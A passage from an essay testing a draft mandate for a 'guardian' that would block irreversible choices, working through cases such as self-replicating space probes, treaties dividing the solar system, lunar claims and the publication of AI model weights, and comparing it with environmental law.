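A self-replicating probe is a spacecraft that would build copies of itself from material it finds on arrival. The copies would do the same, so one launch could eventually reach much of the galaxy. The draft gives a clear answer here because nobody could easily call the probe back. Suppose it leaves at 50 percent of the speed of light, and ten years later people regret the launch and send a second craft after it at 60 percent. By then the probe is five light-years away, farther than the nearest star beyond the Sun. The second craft gains a tenth of a light-year each year, so it needs fifty years to catch up.

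The evidence clause makes the mandate too strict about milder versions. A company might want to send machines that copy themselves five times, mine one asteroid and then stop. If the limit on copying works, people could probably collect the machines within fifty years. But a copying error might remove the limit, and the company would have to show that the risk of such an error is negligible before anyone had operated such a machine in space. It may never be able to show this, and the world would then lose a useful mine.

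The mandate is also too weak on the steps before a launch. Publishing a complete probe design wouldn't launch anything, and everyone could still refuse to build it. But if a thousand groups could afford to build one, they would be unlikely to all refuse. This is why the commitment clause refers to realistic refusal, but to apply it the guardian would have to predict how all those groups will behave.

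A treaty that permanently divides up the solar system is harder to classify. Signing it changes nothing physically, and the parties could amend it the next day if they all agreed. But they might not agree, because the countries that benefited from the division would have to consent. California's guidelines on irreversible change also rely on predicting whether a reversal is likely. The time to act is fairly clear, because a government that signs a treaty can usually still refuse to ratify it. The guardian should review the treaty before signature if signing would start a rush of investment that made later refusal unrealistic.

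The mandate could block something valuable. Suppose a treaty permanently reserved nine-tenths of the solar system for later generations. The mandate's wording would cover it, because the treaty would permanently take away the choice to use those resources from most people alive. Yet the treaty would do more for a long reflection than most things the guardian could do. A version that let later generations change the terms would avoid the problem, but it would also protect them less from one another.

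The mandate also fails to cover a division of space that happens without an agreement. If a hundred companies each occupy one good site on the Moon, no single claim binds most of humanity, so the guardian has to allow each one. The American court that considered drilling in grizzly habitat worried about the same kind of accumulation. Early occupation needn't be decisive, though. *Could a first mover lock everyone out of outer space?* (Stone, Parrack and Moorhouse, 2026) estimates that a first mover that filled useful orbits with data centers or claimed the best lunar sites could make a comparable presence in space $49–73 billion more expensive for a rival. That is roughly 5–7 percent of a project costing about $1 trillion, which a rival could pay, so the guardian would be right to leave such claims alone unless they kept accumulating.

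Publishing an AI model's weights is irreversible in the simplest sense, since anyone can copy the file and nobody can recall the copies. If the mandate covered every act that people can't take back, the guardian would have to block every release of weights and the publication of every book. The draft avoids this by basing the test on which choices an act removes. Most models soon have better successors, and an old copy may not matter to anyone ten years later. But if a model could help its users make a pandemic virus, publishing it would remove humanity's choice to keep that ability rare, and a pandemic could do permanent harm long before the model became obsolete.

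Everything therefore depends on knowing what the model can do, which tests may not establish. Another Forethought post discusses models that keep improving when given more computing power per task than they ever had in training. AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing program, had about 0.4 seconds per move in training but about a minute in a tournament, and it benefited from the extra time. With such models, testers can rule out a dangerous ability only up to the level of computing power they can afford to test. Someone who downloads the weights may be able to afford more, or may retrain the model.

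The evidence clause requires the publisher to show that the threat is negligible, so the guardian would block almost any powerful model once somebody described a plausible danger. If the guardian had to prove the danger instead, it would fail to block models whose dangers testers lack the resources to find. A standstill of a few months for testing would help when more testing would settle the question, but it would do little about theft, which can put the same weights into circulation without anyone asking for permission.

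### Where the analogy with environmental law fails

Courts can reverse an environmental agency's decisions, and a legislature can rewrite its powers, as Congress did after *TVA v. Hill*. A guardian of humanity's choices would need similar supervision, but no existing court or assembly represents the whole world, let alone later generations. The draft's elected assembly might be harder to create than the guardian, and it could give in to short-term pressure, much as Congress did when it ordered the Tellico Dam finished.

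A guardian that nobody supervises becomes a permanent commitment itself. *Is Optimal Reflection Competitive with Extinction Risk Reduction?* argues that there may be only a small window to lock in existential security and good reflection, and that doing so is essential. But an authority that nobody could ever abolish would take away a choice about the long-term future, so the draft mandate would require the guardian to block its own creation. A mandate that expires unless people renew it avoids this contradiction. The repeatedly extended convention works roughly this way, though its protection lapses if a renewal vote fails.

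Ecologists have baselines for judging damage. They can compare a trawled patch of seafloor with an untrawled one nearby, and they can measure how fast peat builds up. No second human civilization exists for comparison, and the present one already contains the results of earlier lock-ins, such as national borders and the extinction of many languages. A guardian that treated today's options as the baseline would favor whoever benefits from today's arrangements. It might also fail to recognize recovery. Suppose a settlement plan removes a choice in 2100, and by 2300 people's values have changed so much that nobody wants the choice back. Biologists can check whether a frog population has returned, but philosophers could disagree for a long time about whether those people have recovered from the loss or are living with its effects.

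Most of the laws behind the sample clauses call for something weaker than a veto, so officials have decades of practice using the word "irreversible" where mistakes do little harm. They have far less experience using it as a ground for refusal, and most of that comes from laws protecting listed species or mapped sites, where people can at least agree on what they are protecting.

The last difference is that a guardian's refusal could permanently remove a choice from everyone it stops, whereas leaving the Brown Mountain forest alone for a season kept both the frogs and the timber available. The guardian would refuse anyone who wanted to hand the reflection over to AI and finish within months, since Torges describes that transfer as giving up control over the entire future. A refusal also binds only those who obey it. If the guardian stopped ninety-nine countries from launching probes and the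 hundredth launched anyway, the guardian would have helped decide which country gets the galaxy.

To prevent that outcome, the guardian would need to control access to space, and that control is itself dangerous. Stone and colleagues estimate that a first mover could set up interceptors to attack rockets as they leave Earth for about $150–390 billion, or $0.6–1.6 trillion over twenty years, assuming today's fixed launch sites. They describe the system as a way for one power to try to keep its rivals out of space by force, and think the United States could afford it. A guardian able to stop every probe would have much the same equipment and would differ only in its mandate, which anyone who captured the guardian could ignore.
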